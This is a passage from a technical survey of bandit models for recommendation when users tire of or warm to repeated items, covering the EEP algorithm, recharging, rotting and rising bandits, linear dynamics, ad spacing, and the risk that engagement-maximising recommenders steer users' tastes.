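Rotation isn't ideal because it plays the weak items as often as item 5. The four-round loop plays item 5 every second round and fills the gaps with the next two best items. It does as well as the schedule found by a day of computing, so a good schedule for a satiating listener can be very simple. However, choosing the loop requires knowing the items' parameters at least roughly.

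### Learning the parameters

Leqi and colleagues' learning algorithm, *Explore-Estimate-Plan* (EEP), has three stages.

It first plays each item many times in a row before moving to the next. This exploration takes about $T^{2/3}$ rounds in total. In a session of 1,000 rounds with five items, that is about 100 rounds, or 20 consecutive plays of each item.

It then estimates each item's parameters. The first play gives $b$ directly, because satiation starts at zero. Every later play gives a shortfall, $x_j = b - r_j$, and for consecutive plays the shortfalls satisfy

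$$x_{j+1} = \gamma x_j + \lambda\gamma + \text{noise}.$$

If we plot each shortfall against the one before, the points scatter around a straight line with slope $\gamma$ and intercept $\lambda\gamma$. EEP fits this line by least squares and divides the intercept by the slope to get $\lambda$. Song A's first four ratings were 10, 9, 8.5 and 8.25, so its shortfalls were 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The points (0, 1), (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.75) lie on a line with slope 0.5 and intercept 1, which gives the correct values, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$.

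With noise, the estimation errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of plays $n$ grows. The proof is harder than for ordinary least squares because each shortfall depends on the previous one.

For the remaining rounds, EEP gives its estimates to the $w$-lookahead planner, which uses the record of what the service has played but no further ratings. A service could therefore stop asking for ratings after the exploration stage, but it would then never find out if its estimates were wrong.

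### Judging the learner

Leqi and colleagues take their performance measure from *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) and call it *w-step lookahead regret*. It divides the session into blocks of $w$ rounds. For each block, a benchmark planner given the true parameters picks the best schedule, starting from the state in which the learner has left the user. The regret is the total reward by which the learner falls short of these schedules.

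The benchmark starts from the learner's own state partly because a service can't reset a user's memory between blocks the way a researcher can restart a computer game. For planners that choose greedily, Pike-Burke and Grünewälder also argue that a benchmark with its own history could end up in a very different state, so one early mistake might count heavily against the learner.

But this choice hides some failures. If a learner has worn out every song, the benchmark starts with the same tired listener, and the regret doesn't include what the learner could have earned by resting the songs earlier. The problem is worst for short blocks. With $w = 1$, the greedy policy has zero regret by definition, even in the example where it loses 0.24 points per round.

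Longer blocks reduce the problem, as Pike-Burke and Grünewälder prove for a model in which items recover fully within a fixed number of rounds. If recovery takes at most 10 rounds and the best schedule repeats every 5, planning 50 rounds at a time achieves at least about 80% of the best possible reward over a long session.

EEP's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{K}\; T^{2/3} \log T$$

for $K$ items, provided that $w$ is no more than $T^{2/3}$ and $T$ exceeds a threshold that the theorem doesn't specify. The $T^{2/3}$ comes from the same trade-off as in explore-then-commit. Each item gets about $T^{2/3}/K$ exploratory plays, so the estimates are off by roughly $\sqrt{K}\,T^{-1/3}$, which costs about $\sqrt{K}\,T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring the logarithm, a session eight times as long has four times the regret, so the average loss per round halves.

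Leqi and colleagues leave open whether $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate, though Hwang and colleagues later reached $\sqrt{T}$ in a related model. The theorem also compares EEP only with schedules that are fixed at the start of each block. A planner that reacted to each rating could do better, because an unexpectedly low rating shows that the listener is more tired of the item than predicted. The paper bounds the loss of such planners only to order $T^2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ measures the amount of exploration data. This is smaller than $T$ only if $n$ exceeds $T^2$, which is 10,000 for a session of 100 rounds.

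In simulations with the same five items, the errors in the estimates of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ fell at the predicted rate. Leqi and colleagues then ran EEP for sessions of 60 to 400 rounds, with windows of 2, 5, 8 and 10, and averaged 20 runs of each. Regret grew roughly as $T^{2/3}$, as the theorem predicts. They also ran sessions of up to 800 rounds, with five runs each.

These results confirm the growth rate but don't show whether EEP is worth using. Leqi and colleagues didn't compare it with UCB or with simple rotation, which needs no exploration. That comparison matters most for short sessions, because exploration takes up about a quarter of a 60-round session but only about a seventh of a 400-round one.

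### One rating fixes the starting point

EEP takes $b$ from a single rating and never revises it. This is correct in the model because noise affects only satiation, and a new item has no satiation yet. Real first ratings vary for other reasons, such as a distraction or a careless click.

Suppose song A's first rating is one point too low, so the ratings are 9, 9, 8.5 and 8.25. The shortfalls become 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and least squares now gives $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. EEP would therefore estimate that the listener's satiation never fades, when half of it actually fades each round.

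Leqi and colleagues note that their planning results still hold if the ratings have noise of their own, but the learning stage doesn't allow for it. EEP can't simply estimate $b$ from the later plays either. In terms of ratings, the fitted line is

$$r_{j+1} = \gamma r_j + (1-\gamma)\,b - \lambda\gamma,$$

so consecutive plays reveal only the slope and one combination of $b$ and $\lambda$. A song with a high base reward and strong satiation can produce the same line as one with a lower base reward and weak satiation. Playing each item at two different spacings would separate them, because the spacing changes how $b$ and $\lambda$ combine.

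*Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) allows noise in both the rewards and the hidden state. Its algorithm explores with random choices and fits all the rewards together, so no single rating decides the estimate. This is only a partial fix because the model has no base reward, so a user with no history has an expected reward of zero whatever the service recommends.

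### Similar items and items that improve

In the rebounding bandits model, satiation with one item has no effect on any other. Leqi and colleagues give the example of a diner who is sick of pizza from one restaurant, Di Fara's, and would probably avoid another, Grimaldi's, as well. In the model, the diner would enjoy Grimaldi's as much as if they had never eaten at Di Fara's.

This can make a schedule look much better than it is. Suppose two songs by the same singer both have song A's parameters, and the listener tires of the singer rather than the individual songs. The model predicts that alternating them will yield 9.33 points per play, but the listener hears the singer every round, so the reward settles at 8.

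Treating each singer as one item would fix this example, but someone has to know which grouping matters. Leqi and colleagues leave links between items to future work. Choi and colleagues add these links by letting every recommendation change a shared hidden state, which makes planning harder.

The model also can't represent sensitization. Since $\lambda$ can't be negative, playing an item can lower its later expected rewards but not raise them. EEP keeps its estimate of $\lambda$ nonnegative by taking the absolute value.

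Song C in the previous section gave rewards of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8. Its shortfalls are negative, and the line through them has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −1.2, so $\lambda$ should be −1.5. EEP records it as 1.5 and therefore predicts a reward of about 0 for the sixth play in a row, when the actual reward is 8. As a result, it treats the song that improves most as one to avoid repeating.

Keeping the minus sign would give a prediction of 8.03. A service could easily make that change, but the proof that rotation is optimal for identical items would no longer apply, since plays close together would raise each other's reward. A single stock also could not produce an inverted U, because it can only raise an item's reward with repetition or only lower it. A rise followed by a fall would need at least two stocks that build up at different speeds.

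Leqi and colleagues acknowledge that satiation is only one way tastes can change, and suggest also modeling brand loyalty. Choi and colleagues' model allows past recommendations to raise or lower later rewards. In *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2022) instead let an item's reward depend on how long ago the service last switched to or from it, and assume little about the form of that dependence.

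### Boring people in order to learn

EEP explores by playing the same item repeatedly, which is what satiates people most. In the 1,000-round example, it plays an item 20 times in a row. People heard the chorus 20 times in Galak, Redden and Kruger's experiment, and some were still tired of the song three weeks later. In the model, a listener with $\gamma = 0.5$ would have almost recovered after five rounds. The model also assumes that users stay to the end, so the algorithm isn't penalized if a listener gives up during exploration.

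Leqi and colleagues show that EEP can play the items in rotation while exploring and still have regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The estimation requires that plays of an item be evenly spaced. If plays are $m$ rounds apart, the slope of the line is $\gamma^m$ instead of $\gamma$, and EEP takes the $m$th root to estimate $\gamma$.

The gentler schedule makes $\gamma$ harder to estimate, which the order of the bound doesn't show. With five items in rotation and $\gamma = 0.5$, the slope is only 0.03, because very little satiation survives from one play to the next. A small error in the slope becomes an error about three times as large in $\gamma$. If the slopes are equally precise for the same number of plays, rotation needs about ten times as many plays to estimate $\gamma$ with the same precision. But a service that can rotate its items this widely loses little to satiation and has less need to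 know $\gamma$.

For services that people use only briefly, the paper describes collecting many short sequences instead of one long one. This avoids long runs of the same item, but it assumes satiation has returned to zero by the start of each sequence. Hwang and colleagues' algorithm needs no separate exploration stage because it updates its estimates after every block of recommendations.

### No test on people

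All the evidence for EEP comes from simulated users who follow the model exactly. The simulations can check the mathematics and the code, but they can't show that people's enjoyment falls and recovers as the model assumes. Choi and colleagues also used only synthetic data.

In their 2023 comic-strip study, Leqi and colleagues listed rebounding bandits among the models that lacked evidence about whether tastes change within a short session. They didn't test EEP on readers.

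But the ratings from that experiment could test the model's equations. If every series satiates readers as the model describes, the CYCLE and REPEAT groups should give the same average rating to the first strip of a series. The REPEAT group's ratings should then fall below the CYCLE group's, with the gap growing quickly at first and more slowly later until it levels off. Researchers could estimate $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ from how the gap grows.

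The light readers' ratings fit this loosely. The model can't produce the heavy readers' preference for blocks with any allowed values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, though that preference may have been due to chance.

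## Other reward models: waiting time, repeat counts and links between items

The rebounding model can't represent a diner who tires of pizza in general, or a reader who warms to a comic strip after several in a row. Other bandit models can represent one or both. In some, an item's reward depends only on the time since it last appeared or the number of times it has appeared. In others, one item can change the reward of another.

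### Time since the last play

In the simplest of these models, an item that last appeared $\tau$ rounds ago has an expected reward of $p(\tau)$. In 2018, Immorlica and Kleinberg introduced *recharging bandits*, in which $p(\tau)$ never falls as the wait grows. Each item has its own curve, so a song might recover in three rounds and a long film in three hundred.

Blocking bandits are the all-or-nothing case. After each play, an item is unavailable for a fixed number of rounds and then returns at full value. *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the order of plays matters even in very small problems. In a version of the paper's example, two hits are worth 1 point each and can return every fourth round, while a filler song is worth 0.5 and can return every second round. A greedy service plays both hits, then the filler, and then has nothing to play in the fourth round,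 so it earns 2.5 points every four rounds. Playing the filler after each hit earns 3.

Basu and colleagues prove that over a long session the greedy policy earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. In the worst case they construct, it earns about 75%. Ranking items by reward per round of waiting can do far worse. Suppose ten songs are worth 1 point each and can return every tenth round, while another is worth 0.11 and is always available. The ratio is 0.1 for each good song and 0.11 for the weak one, so this rule plays the weak song forever. It earns 0.11 points per round, while rotating the other ten would earn 1.

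If the service doesn't know the rewards, it can recommend the available item with the highest upper confidence bound. The regret then grows only as $\log T$, partly because the algorithm has to try other items whenever the best one is unavailable. But Basu and colleagues measure this regret against the greedy policy, not the best schedule.

Finding the best schedule is hard even when every curve is known. Suppose one song does best every second round, another every third round and another every sixth. These rates add up to one play per round (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). But if the first song plays in every odd round, the second would alternate between odd and even rounds, so both would sometimes be due in the same round.

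*Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022) starts from ideal gaps like these. It solves a simplified problem that ignores collisions, where several items are due at once, and proves that the solution gives every item a single ideal gap, with at most one exception. The paper's schedule starts each item at a random point and then makes it due at its own gap. When items collide, the schedule plays the one with the highest reward.

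In the example, the chance that at least one song is due in a given round is $1 - \frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac56$, or 72%. With many items that each come due rarely, this chance can fall to about 63%, or $1 - 1/e$, and the schedule is guaranteed to earn that fraction of the best long-run reward. The best earlier guarantee for rising curves of any shape was 25%. Immorlica and Kleinberg had come arbitrarily close to the optimum, but only for curves on which each extra round of rest adds no more than the one before.

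Other versions make different assumptions about the curve. In the delay-dependent bandits of Cella and Cesa-Bianchi (2020), the reward follows a formula with a few unknown parameters and reaches its maximum after a delay that differs between items. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder assume no formula, and their curves can fall as well as rise. One of their examples is a television series that viewers lose interest in if they haven't seen it recently.

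Pike-Burke and Grünewälder learn such curves with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that here assumes similar waits give similar rewards. A rating after a four-round wait therefore also improves the estimates for three and five rounds. Their regret bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to slowly growing factors, and depends very little on the number of possible waits, but it requires the service to know in advance roughly how smooth the curves are. If a service instead treated every combination of item and wait as a separate arm, 30 possible waits would make its regret bound about 5.5 times as large as for the items alone.

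All these models measure waiting time from the most recent play, so they treat an item played once the same as one played twenty times. In the rebounding example, song A was worth 9 points one round after a single play but only 8 after a long unbroken run. A curve based on waiting time has to give the same value in both cases.

### Number of plays

In *rotting bandits*, an item's reward falls with each play and never recovers. Suppose successive plays of one song are worth 9, 7, 5 and 3 points, and successive plays of another are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2. A greedy service that knows these values collects 9, 8, 7, 6 and so on. No schedule of the same length can do better, because these are the highest values across the two lists. Greedy is always optimal when rewards only fall with use, since every item's best plays come first. For services that must learn the values, Seznec and colleagues give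 a near-optimal algorithm.

In *rising bandits*, also called improving bandits, an item's reward rises with repeated plays instead of falling. The service therefore has to play an item while its rewards are low to reach the higher ones. Heidari, Kearns and Roth studied both rising and falling rewards in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (2016).

If the service knows every curve, the best plan is to play a single item throughout. Suppose a plan splits the rounds between two items, and moving one round from the first to the second would raise the total reward. Moving another round would then help at least as much, because the second item has improved and the first item's remaining plays are worth no more than the one just given up. Policy regret against the best single item is therefore the right measure here, although it set too low a standard for songs that go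 stale.

A service that doesn't know the curves may have no good way to find that item. Suppose it has 100 genres and 1,000 rounds. Every genre earns 0.01 points on its first play, and each later play earns 0.01 more than the one before. After 100 plays, the reward levels off at 1 point per play for 99 of the genres, but for one it keeps rising, reaching 10 points on the 1,000th play. Playing that genre in every round earns 5,005 points in total.

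The genres look identical until the 101st play, and in 1,000 rounds the service can play at most nine genres 101 times each. If the good genre is equally likely to be any of the 100, the service has at most a 9% chance of finding it. If it doesn't find it, it earns at most 1 point per round. Its expected total therefore can't exceed $0.09 \times 5{,}005 + 0.91 \times 1{,}000$, or about 1,360 points, which is 27% of the best possible. With 400 genres, 399 of which stop improving after 50 plays, the limit falls to about 14%.

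This happens even though no genre's gains ever speed up. That assumption helps the service rule out items. If a song's last two plays were worth 5 and 5.2, the value of a play can rise by at most 0.2 each time, so it can't exceed 7.2 within the next ten plays. The service can drop the song if another one already earns more than that. With real ratings, though, noise would easily hide a gain of 0.2. Without the assumption, the service could never safely drop anything, because a song that has earned nothing for 500 plays might earn 10 points on the next one.

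Models based only on play counts don't account for the time between plays. In these models, a song that has grown stale with repetition (a "rotting" song) is just as stale after a year's rest, and a song that has grown more enjoyable with repetition (a "rising" song) keeps all of that gain.

### Runs, breaks and recent choices

In the last-switch-dependent bandits of Laforgue and colleagues, an item's reward depends on how long it has been shown without interruption or, if it isn't being shown, how long it has been absent. The reward can vary with either length of time in almost any way. For example, a viewer could enjoy a series more over the first few episodes in a row, then tire of it, and then enjoy it again after a break.

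This flexibility makes the greedy policy unreliable. When rewards depend only on waiting time and extra rest brings diminishing gains, the greedy policy earns at least half of the best possible total. In Laforgue and colleagues' model, it can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of that total. Suppose one song is worth 1 point after a break but only 0.1 on each immediate repeat, while another is worth 0 on the first play of a run and 1 point on every later play. The greedy policy never plays the second song, because its first play would always earn less than another play of the first song. Over 20 rounds the greedy policy earns 2.9 points, while playing the second song throughout earns 19.

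According to *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023), Laforgue and colleagues divide the session into blocks and look for the best sequence within each. Their method's regret grows more slowly than the session's length. However, the model keeps no record of the previous run once the service switches items, so after one round of something else, it treats a listener who has just heard a song 20 times the same as one who heard it once.

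*Linear Bandits with Memory*, by Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2024), instead uses a fixed window of recent choices and describes each item by its features, such as tempo or genre. The model builds a matrix that records how much of each feature the user has had in that window, then raises the matrix to a power. In a simple case, a feature that appeared $n$ times in the window has its value multiplied by $(1+n)^a$. If $a$ is −0.5, three recent appearances halve the value, and if $a$ is 0.5, they double it. Choosing one item therefore also changes the value of other items that share its features. But the model uses the same power for every feature, so it can't make one feature tiring and another more appealing.

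### A shared state and changing tastes

Links between items can also come from the user's general state. In Khosravi and colleagues' bandits with evolving states, a hidden number, the state, scales every item's click rate. Each recommendation moves the state part of the way towards a level specific to the item shown. Suppose a clickbait headline has a 50% chance of a click when the state is 1 but pulls the state towards 0.2, while an ordinary article has a 30% chance in the same state and pulls it towards 1. Showing only clickbait eventually lowers the click rate to 10%, while showing only ordinary articles keeps it at 30%. A single number can represent ad blindness or a user's loss of trust in a site, but it can't represent someone who is tired of jazz and not of folk.

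*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models how people's choices change. The service shows a menu of items, and the user picks one with a probability proportional to its score. Scores depend on the mix of items the user has chosen before, with recent choices counting most.

Suppose a service has four songs and shows two at a time, and each song's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of recent choices. If one song has made up 70% of recent choices and the others 10% each, the favourite scores 0.73 and the others 0.19, so the listener picks the favourite 79% of the time it is shown. For the listener to choose all four equally often, the service would have to show the favourite in about 32% of pairs and each of the others in about 56%.

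The service can't raise the favourite's share to 90% straight away, because at first the listener picks something else 21% of the time even if the favourite is on every menu. But if the favourite stays on every menu, its growing share raises its score, which raises its share further, until the share settles at about 86%. If the score is 0.01 plus 0.99 times the share, so that unfamiliar songs get almost no attention, the share settles at over 98%.

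Agarwal and Brown's guarantees depend on how long the user's memory is. When memory is long, their algorithm achieves sublinear regret against any mix of choices that the service could produce regardless of the user's past choices. If scores also grow roughly in proportion to familiarity, and memory is still much shorter than the session, the algorithm achieves sublinear regret against almost any mix. When memory is short, some patterns of preference would take impractically long to learn.

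The reward in this model goes to the service and could be a sale or advertising income. It depends on which item the user chooses, not on how much the user enjoys it. The user always picks something, so the model can't represent someone who tires of all the items and leaves.

### Linking every pair of items

Latent linear dynamics is the most general of these models. Choi and colleagues describe the user by a hidden list of numbers, $x_t$, and each recommendation by another list, $u_t$:

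$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad r_t = u_t^\top C x_t + z_t.$$

The matrix $B$ sets how a recommendation changes the user's state, and $A$ sets how the state fades and spreads. The matrix $C$ sets how much the current state helps or hurts each possible recommendation. All three matrices are unknown to the service. The terms $w_t$ and $z_t$ are noise.

Without the noise, a recommendation made $d$ rounds ago changes the current reward by $u_t^\top C A^{d-1} B u_{t-d}$, so every ordered pair of items can have its own effect at each delay $d$. For example, pizza at one restaurant can make pizza at another less appealing, and a salty snack can make a cold drink more appealing. In the rebounding model, a play $d$ rounds ago lowers the reward by $\lambda\gamma^d$, but only if it was the same item.

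Choi and colleagues show that planning is hard even when the service knows the matrices, because it includes some notoriously difficult optimization problems. Their approximation solves an easier problem and rounds the answer. In sessions of up to 16 rounds, which are short enough to check every sequence, it came very close to the best sequence. A simpler heuristic fell further behind as sessions grew longer.

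Choi and colleagues' algorithm explores at random and then commits to a plan, which gives a regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. Hwang and colleagues' algorithm learns throughout the session, which reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, though the actual regrets also depend on constants and logarithmic factors.

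The main obstacle is that every rating depends on the whole history. Hwang and colleagues deal with this by planning recommendations in blocks of $m + L$. During the first $m$ rounds of a block, the user's reactions still depend on the previous block, so the algorithm doesn't learn from those ratings. By the last $L$ rounds, the ratings depend almost entirely on recommendations within the block. For example, if half of a recommendation's influence remains after each round, less than 1% is left after seven.

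The algorithm can then treat each possible block as an arm with a nearly fixed reward, because the same block produces about the same ratings in those last rounds whenever the service uses it. Repeating the best block also does almost as well as the best possible sequence. The losses occur mainly where one block meets the next, so using longer blocks reduces them.

In two simulated systems, the block algorithm earned reward faster than exploring and then committing. Its lead grew most clearly in the system where the effects of old recommendations faded slowly. Each block in that system had 44 rounds with eight options per round, so there were about $5 \times 10^{39}$ possible blocks. In practice, a service would have to use an approximately best block, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also compares the algorithm with the best sequence fixed in advance, not with a planner that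 reacts to ratings.

### The rebounding model as a special case

The rebounding model fits inside Hwang and colleagues' model almost exactly. Take songs A and B from the earlier example, with base rewards of 10 and 9. Half of each song's staleness survives each round, and each unit lowers the reward by 2 points. Let $u_t$ be (1, 0) when the service plays A and (0, 1) when it plays B, and set

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{bmatrix} -2 & 0 & 10 \\ 0 & -2 & 9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

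The first two numbers in the state are the staleness of A and B. The third supplies the base rewards, because playing either song sets it to 1 for the next round. If the service plays A repeatedly, the second and third plays correctly earn 9 and 8.5 points. The formula is wrong only in the first round, when it gives a reward of 0 instead of 10 because all three numbers start at zero. This error doesn't affect how regret grows.

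Rebounding bandits can therefore have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the best fixed schedule for the whole session, if the service can find the best block. The $T^{2/3}$ bound that Leqi and colleagues proved for EEP uses lookahead regret, which is an easier comparison. Rebounding bandits fit Hwang and colleagues' model only because it allows any bounded set of recommendations. In Choi and colleagues' version, every entry of $u_t$ is 1 or −1, so the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) aren't available.

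Small changes to the matrices add two effects that the rebounding model lacks. If the 0 in the second row of $B$ is replaced with 0.25, each play of A also makes the listener partly tired of B. If a −2 in $C$ is replaced with a positive number, the listener enjoys a song more with repetition.

The linear model can also make a song's reward rise and then fall, but only under the awkward condition that recent plays raise the reward and older ones lower it. This is because the reward after $n$ plays in a row is the base reward plus the separate effects of the plays made 1, 2, and so on up to $n$ rounds ago.

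Suppose a play $d$ rounds ago adds $4 \times 0.5^d - 0.5 \times 0.9^d$ points to a song's reward. In an unbroken run, the reward rises to 2.3 points above its starting level by the fourth play and then declines. But a single play adds 1.55 points to the reward of a replay in the next round, only 0.14 to that of a replay three rounds later, and slightly lowers the reward of any replay after that. The model therefore gives back-to-back repeats higher rewards than spaced ones at first, whereas gaps between plays preserved people's enjoyment in Galak and colleagues' song experiment.

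### When to show an advertisement

One way around this problem is to let familiarity depend on a count that never fades, while tedium depends on time. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, use this structure to schedule repeated advertisements. The reward from a showing at time $t_i$, after $i$ earlier ones, is

$$B(i) - \gamma \sum_{j<i} \delta^{\,t_i - t_j}.$$

$B(i)$ represents mere exposure and the gradual loss of novelty, so in Darmasubramanian and colleagues' examples it rises with each showing but by less each time. The sum is the annoyance left over from earlier showings, where $\gamma$ is its strength and $\delta$ is the share that survives each unit of time. In the rebounding model, $\gamma$ is the share that survives. Darmasubramanian and colleagues call the annoyance "operant conditioning", a term psychologists use for learning from rewards and punishments.

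For a fixed number of ads, the $B$ terms have the same sum whatever the timing, so the best schedule minimizes the sum of $\delta^{\,t_i - t_j}$ over all pairs of ads. The first and last ads belong at the two ends of the session, since moving either inwards only brings it closer to the rest.

Even spacing is not always best for the others. Suppose the service shows four ads, annoyance halves every minute, and the session lasts 3.585 minutes, so $\delta^T$ is about 1/12.

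| Schedule | Gaps in minutes | Total over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 1.195, 1.195, 1.195 | 1.775 |
| Best spacing | 1, 1.585, 1 | 1.750 |

The second of the four ads has one ad before it and two after it. If the ads start evenly spaced, moving the second slightly earlier increases its overlap with the first ad but reduces its overlap with the other two by more. These effects balance at the best spacing, where the second ad's overlap with the first is 1/2 and its overlaps with the third and fourth are 1/3 and 1/6, which also add up to 1/2. The third ad's position mirrors the second's. With more ads, the middle gaps are equal and the two outer gaps are shorter.

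The longer annoyance lasts, the closer the ads move to the start and end, and eventually several fall at the same moment. For six ads in an hour of music, with 98% of the annoyance remaining after each minute, the best schedule has two ads at the start, one after about 17 minutes, one after about 43, and two at the end. Its total is 8.30, about 7% lower than the 8.89 for even spacing. When annoyance fades quickly, even spacing is almost optimal.

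Darmasubramanian and colleagues' algorithm finds these times with an error that shrinks exponentially as the number of ads grows. To choose the number of ads, it computes the best schedule for each possible number and compares the total rewards, including the $B$ terms.

The ads cluster near the start and end of the session because the model leaves out everything before the first minute and after the last, so an ad at either end has neighbours on only one side. If another session begins soon after this one, the listener hears four ads almost together. On an endless, repeating schedule, which has no edges, even spacing would be best. Satiation in the rebounding model has the same mathematical form, so by the same reasoning, repeats of a favourite song would go near the start and end of a playlist.

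The evidence for the advertising model comes only from simulations that assume it is correct. Darmasubramanian and colleagues also point to two experiments, with 327 and 129 people, in which people minded ads less at the beginning than in the middle. But those experiments don't test the model's explanation, because the model includes no penalty for interrupting a program and moves ads to the ends only to keep them apart. Nelson and colleagues' television viewers, by contrast, often enjoyed programs more with breaks in the middle.

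### Which models can express which effects

| Effect | Models that can express it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery during a break | Recharging, blocking, recovering and delay-dependent bandits | One play and twenty plays leave the user in the same state |
| Satiation that builds up over several plays and recovers | Rebounding bandits, latent linear dynamics, linear bandits with memory, the advertising model | Each assumes a particular form of build-up and recovery |
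| Decline that never recovers | Rotting bandits | Rest has no effect |
| Improvement with repetition | Rising bandits, last-switch-dependent bandits, linear bandits with memory, latent linear dynamics | The service may have to play many weak items before finding one that improves |
| A rise followed by a fall | Last-switch-dependent bandits, the advertising model, latent linear dynamics | The first forgets a run after one switch, the second never lets familiarity fade, and the third initially favours back-to-back repeats |
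| Loss of interest while away | Recovering bandits, last-switch-dependent bandits | Neither keeps a full record of earlier plays |
| Satiation that spreads to similar items | Linear bandits with memory, latent linear dynamics | The service must know the items' features or learn an effect for every pair |
| Tiredness or distrust that affects every item | Bandits with evolving states, latent linear dynamics | A single shared state can't also represent boredom with one genre |
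| Choices that drift towards familiar items | Adaptive preferences | Enjoyment isn't part of the model |
| Wanting an item more while enjoying it less | Adaptive preferences, in part | Choices and rewards are separate, but past choices don't change the reward from an item |

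## What to aim for when recommendations change what people enjoy

Nearly all the planners in the last two sections aim to maximize total reward. When rewards depend on what a person has already seen, a planner can raise that total by finding items the person enjoys, or by changing the person so that they respond more strongly to the items it has. The total alone doesn't show which of these happened.

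### Raising the score by moving the person

As in matrix factorization, Curmei and colleagues describe a user's tastes by a list of numbers, $\pi$, and each item by another, $v$, with the inner product of the two as the average rating. Their rule for mere exposure is

$$\pi \leftarrow \pi + \gamma\,(v - \pi),$$

so each recommendation moves the user's tastes a share $\gamma$ of the way towards the item, whether or not they like it.

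Suppose a listener's tastes for jazz and folk, in that order, start at (1, 0). A jazz song at (1, 0) earns 1 point per play and leaves those tastes unchanged. A folk song at (0, 1.5) could provoke a stronger response, but it earns nothing on its first play. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it earns more than the jazz song from the seventh play onward, and over 14 or more rounds, playing only folk earns more in total than playing only jazz. After 14 folk plays, the listener would rate the jazz song 0.23. A greedy recommender would never play the folk song, but one that plans far enough ahead can earn more by shifting the listener's taste from jazz to folk.

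The listener's interest in jazz falls because of the rule. Research on mere exposure doesn't imply that coming to like one thing makes people like others less.

The rule for hedonic adaptation pulls tastes back towards a fixed baseline, $\bar\pi$, whatever the service recommends:

$$\pi \leftarrow \pi + \gamma\,(\bar\pi - \pi).$$

Curmei and colleagues combined the two effects using strengths of 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation. At those values, a service that keeps playing the folk song holds the listener's tastes ten elevenths of the way from their baseline to the song. If the service stops, half of that shift fades in about 69 rounds. Despite its name, the adaptation rule doesn't describe satiation, because a listener whose tastes are already at the baseline could hear one song forever without tiring of it.

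A "persistent" recommender shows how a service could exploit mere exposure. The standard version picks items at random but favours those with high predicted ratings. When tastes are fixed, no rule can spread recommendations more evenly across the catalogue at the same average rating. The persistent version also checks which way the user's estimated tastes last moved and drops every item that doesn't lie in that direction. If a listener's tastes have moved from jazz towards folk, it stops recommending anything that might draw them back.

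In a simulation with 1,000 items, the persistent recommender did worse than the standard one when tastes were fixed. When tastes followed the mere exposure rule, it did better on both engagement and diversity. It kept pushing the simulated user's tastes in a circle around the catalogue, so the user liked each new item when it appeared and saw a wide range of items overall. Curmei and colleagues consider such deliberate pushing arguably undesirable, but a company comparing the two systems on engagement and diversity would choose the persistent one.

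These are simulations in which users follow the rule exactly. They show that two common measures can both improve while a system steers its users, but not that any real service does this.

### Why the two effects raise different worries

A planner that models only satiation gains nothing by trying to change a listener's tastes. It gives favourites a break and mixes in other items, which is probably what the listener would ask for anyway. Its mistakes are also mostly temporary, because satiation fades.

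Sensitization gives the planner a reason to concentrate on one thing and keep recommending it through the early plays that the user doesn't much enjoy. A good music teacher does the same, but so could a service that is building a compulsion. Clicks would rise in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence that measures wanting and liking separately, or evidence about whether people would choose the habit for themselves.

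### Engagement that people regret

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online services to a party host who sees an empty bowl of chips and refills it. The guest who emptied it may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and counts only the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants.

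A session in this model has two phases. At first each item is worth $\bar v$ on average but costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the user's interest continues with probability $q$. Once it ends, the user would like to leave, but each item still has a probability $p$ of triggering an impulse to see one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The expected session length and net value are

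$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The table shows what happens when $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
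| Slightly more again | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Session length alone can't distinguish the second row from the third. If a service keeps making its content more moreish, engagement rises until the user abruptly quits, because the user's reflective side decides whether to visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the user's net value is zero at the point of highest engagement along this path. The service in their model is designed to make users happy rather than to maximize profit, but it relies on a wrong interpretation of their behavior.

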